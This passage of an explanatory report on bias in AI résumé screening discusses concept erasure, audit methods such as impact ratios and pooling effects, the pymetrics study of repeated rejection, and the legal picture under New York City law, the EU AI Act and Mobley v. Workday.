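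| Applicant | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Man with three years' experience and the average male style | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Woman with three years' experience and the average female style | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Both applicants have three years' experience, but after group information is removed, the man appears to have two. If the encoder had overstated men's experience by two years on average, this would be a sensible correction. If the men really do have more experience, the removal penalizes an individual man for his group's average. The vectors are the same either way, so no algorithm that uses only the vectors can distinguish the two cases.

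The case for removal is strongest when the labels are unfair, because a model can't reproduce a preference for men if it can't identify which candidates are men. An employer who knows that past decisions were unfair, but not by how much, might reasonably accept some distortion of the facts for this protection. Someone who thinks that women have less experience because employers turned them away may even want equal averages for men and women. But that is a choice about hiring policy, which an employer should make openly rather than leave to a data-processing step.

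Many employers only want an application to get the same score whoever's name is on it, which doesn't require hiding everything that correlates with gender. Scrubbing achieves this for the cues it removes, and MABEL's alignment loss is designed directly for it. If a classifier can guess gender from a scrubbed résumé, it may be using stereotyped wording, which should not affect the score, or a career in midwifery, which should count for a midwife's job. Rubric embeddings avoid some of this difficulty by recording only facts the employer has judged relevant, so nobody has to find and delete the rest.

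Other uses of embeddings need the group information. A historian looking for letters by women needs embeddings that reflect the writer's gender, and a doctor searching patient notes may need results that differ by sex. In systems that write answers from retrieved documents, an embedder biased towards women cancelled the language model's bias towards men, which a neutral embedder couldn't do. Projection and LEACE both work on finished vectors, so an organization can keep the originals for search and make an altered copy for the one decision in which gender shouldn't count.

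## Whether to test the encoder or the outcomes

To find out whether a hiring system is fair, an employer can test the encoder before building on it, check whether swapping the names on applications changes the finished system's decisions, or compare how often the system selects real applicants from different groups. People who think encoders carry stereotypes into decisions have the most reason to start with the encoder. Those who distrust bias scores would skip that test and examine the finished system. Those who blame labels and decision rules would also compare selection rates, because swapping names can miss the effect of unfair labels.

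### What each check can catch

Testing the encoder requires few resources, and a company can do it before it has any applicants. A developer can do it once for everyone who uses the model. It can reveal a length limit that cuts off most of a résumé, or low scores for rare names. But at that stage there are no labels, keyword filters or cut-offs to test. In the earlier example of label bias, women's selection rate was 0.61 times men's when the employer interviewed the top half of applicants and 0.28 times men's when it interviewed the top 5%. A test of the encoder would give the same result for both employers.

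A name-swap test of the finished system covers the encoder, the scoring model and the cut-off together, and it doesn't require knowing any real applicant's race or gender. It can't detect bias that works through anything the swap leaves unchanged, such as the overvalued college majors in Isley and colleagues' rubric experiment.

Selection rates reflect everything that affects the outcome, including who applies and how recruiters use the scores, so they don't show what caused a gap. Equal rates can also hide unfairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 30 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and the system selects 30 qualified people from each group. The rates are equal, but the system rejects a quarter of the qualified women and none of the qualified men.

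Following candidates through each stage can help find the cause of a disparity in outcomes. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) does this for a public employment agency instead of auditing a single algorithm. If women's share of the candidates falls at the ranking stage and stays level afterwards, the ranking software is the first thing to investigate.

### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, the usual way to compare selection rates is the impact ratio:

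impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. That is below four-fifths, or 0.8, the level at which a difference may count as adverse impact. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, also requires the difference to be statistically significant. They test this with:

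z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. For the gap to be statistically significant, z has to be at least 1.96. In the example it is only 1.46, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the employer had selected 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be 2.06 and the gap would be statistically significant.

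Adverse impact can prompt an investigation and serve as evidence in court, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Federal enforcement has weakened. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact, the legal theory behind the rule. Private lawsuits can still rely on it.

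### How pooling hides a disparity

The result also depends on which applicants an auditor counts together. Suppose a system selects people for two jobs:

| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Second job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a large and statistically significant disparity, but the total looks equal. If the first job pays twice as much as the second, group B is worse off in a way the total doesn't show.

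Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the system selects half of all applicants for one job and a tenth for another, regardless of group. If 80 of group A's 100 applicants apply for the first job and 20 for the second, and group B's numbers are reversed, the system selects 42 people from group A and 18 from group B. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although the ratio within each job is 1.

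Testing each job separately also has a drawback, because many jobs attract too few applicants for a significant result. If ten jobs each select 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, none of the gaps is significant alone, but together they give a z of 4.62. An auditor can compare the groups within each job and then combine the differences, which avoids the false disparity in the second example. The auditor would still have to report the separate results, since gaps in opposite directions cancel out when averaged.

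### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling had hidden disparities in real hiring. Their data came from pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers. From December 2018 to December 2022, 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its own database. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position, and employers typically rejected the rest.

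Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratios are 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, both above 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similar combined results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.62% had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. The first group of positions received 25.87% of applications from Black applicants, and the second received 14.74% of applications from Asian applicants. These are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, presents them as shares of applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position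 that had adverse impact against Black applicants.

The gaps in these positions were large. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants would have gone forward, or about 29%. Bommasani and colleagues had already corrected for the number of positions they tested, which reduced the number with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to about 82. But only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the study excluded positions with fewer than 30 such applicants, so it may have missed some disparities.

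The study also gives a reason not to rely on testing models before they are used. pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model while building it, and outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, confirmed this for the seven models they inspected. Real applicants still faced disparities in dozens of positions. Those positions may not have involved any of the seven models, but a model that passes a test on one set of people can still fail on the people who later apply.

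The pymetrics tools used online games to measure applicants' traits, such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. They weren't sentence-embedding models and didn't read résumés, so the study doesn't show whether embedding models disadvantage Black or Asian applicants, or by how much. It also didn't measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so it can't show how much of the disparity was unjustified. Its lesson about pooling does apply to résumé ranking, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out when results are pooled, whichever model produces them.

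### The same rejection at many employers

Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether the models rejected the same people repeatedly. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and 4% of those who applied to ten got none. If each application had independently had the average 41.8% chance of rejection, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This calculation is rough, but repeated rejection was also significantly more common than chance would produce in a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate.

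This pattern doesn't always appear in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues applied the same analysis to the 83,000 applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large US companies, and found about as many repeated rejections as independent decisions would produce. The comparison isn't exact, because those applications were fictitious, were for entry-level jobs, and were designed to be equally appealing.

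Some employers shared a pymetrics model, but most people who applied repeatedly were scored by different models. Their results were still related because pymetrics reused an applicant's game data for up to 330 days, and different models could give the same features similar weights.

Employers that give the same encoder the same résumé text get the same vector, even if their job descriptions differ. If the encoder represents a rare surname or an unfamiliar dialect poorly, the error could affect the applicant at every one of those employers.

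Suppose each employer rejects the lower-scoring half of its applicants, and half of the variation in scores comes from something all the employers share. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that all k employers reject the same person is:

P(all reject) = 1 / (k + 1)

For four employers, that is 20%, compared with 6% if their scores were independent. For ten, it is 9%, compared with 0.1%.

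Some of this agreement would be reasonable, since careful human readers would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. The harm comes from shared errors. Seshadri and colleagues found that the favoured group differed between embedding models, so an applicant whom one encoder ranks too low might do better with another. Applicants lose that chance if every employer uses the same encoder. Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem, because products with a common base model or common training data can make related errors, as Bommasani and colleagues warn. All three models in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment were versions of Mistral-7B. No one appears to have measured how many employers rank résumés with the same encoder, so the size of the effect is unknown.

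In the pymetrics data, applying more widely helped. Bommasani and colleagues had the company run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and each of the 939 people with results got a recommendation from at least 52. But to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, people had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

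A single employer's audit can't detect this problem. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that firms can't fully observe their competitors' decisions, and proposes that the EEOC collect data on who gets rejected and how often. The limits of a single employer's audit are also one of the better arguments for testing encoders. An error at each of a thousand employers may be too small for any of them to notice, but one test of the shared encoder on whole résumés could find it.

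### What the law requires in December 2026

Neither New York City's hiring law nor the EU AI Act requires a separate test of an embedding model, and no ruling in the lawsuit against Workday has imposed one.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit uses impact ratios, which are calculated from the people a tool selects and don't test its encoder. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and the official worked example appears to merge all of it. A tool that selected people for the two jobs in the table could therefore get a perfect ratio. Employers also have discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, which has limited its effect. Fines are up to $1,500 per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

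The EU AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting programs as an example. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a new regulation postponed the high-risk rules for such software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has been in force since 27 July.

Once the rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will need procedures to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that builds a résumé ranker on somebody else's encoder is therefore the ranker's provider and has to check the ranker for bias.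 The Act doesn't require a separate test of the encoder, such as an association test, but the company may need one to find the source of a bias.

The new regulation also makes it easier to compare outcomes by group. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended the exception to organizations that use those systems and to providers of other AI systems and models. If it is strictly necessary and they follow the safeguards, an employer can now use ethnicity data to compare selection rates and an encoder's developer can use it to test the encoder, but neither has to do so.

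In the United States, the main case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after companies that used its hiring software rejected him more than 100 times. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match from "strong" to "low". This resembles ranking résumés by their similarity to a job description, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) doesn't specify whether the tool uses embeddings. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, but Workday told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' products.

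To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. Selection rates can establish the disparity, and a test of the finished tool could help show causation. But a test that only swaps names might miss the problem. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) from Dayton's BIN 1340.

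Workday objected that any effect would vary between employers. Judge Rita Lin replied in the 2025 order that statistics on the net effect of a common policy can support a claim even if some parts of an organization show no disparity. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, recommend a separate result for each position. Pooled evidence could fail to support the plaintiffs' claim if the tools favoured older applicants at some employers and younger ones at others.

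On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin not to let the case proceed as a class action and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the available data didn't include it. It also says that plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

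That comparison is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail anyway. In 2024, employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A more informative test would compare older and younger applicants' selection rates at the same employers before and after those employers turned a feature on. Lin has suggested that graduation years could replace missing ages when the parties identify who belongs in the group, and this test could also use them. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and will hear both of the company's requests on 9 March 2027.
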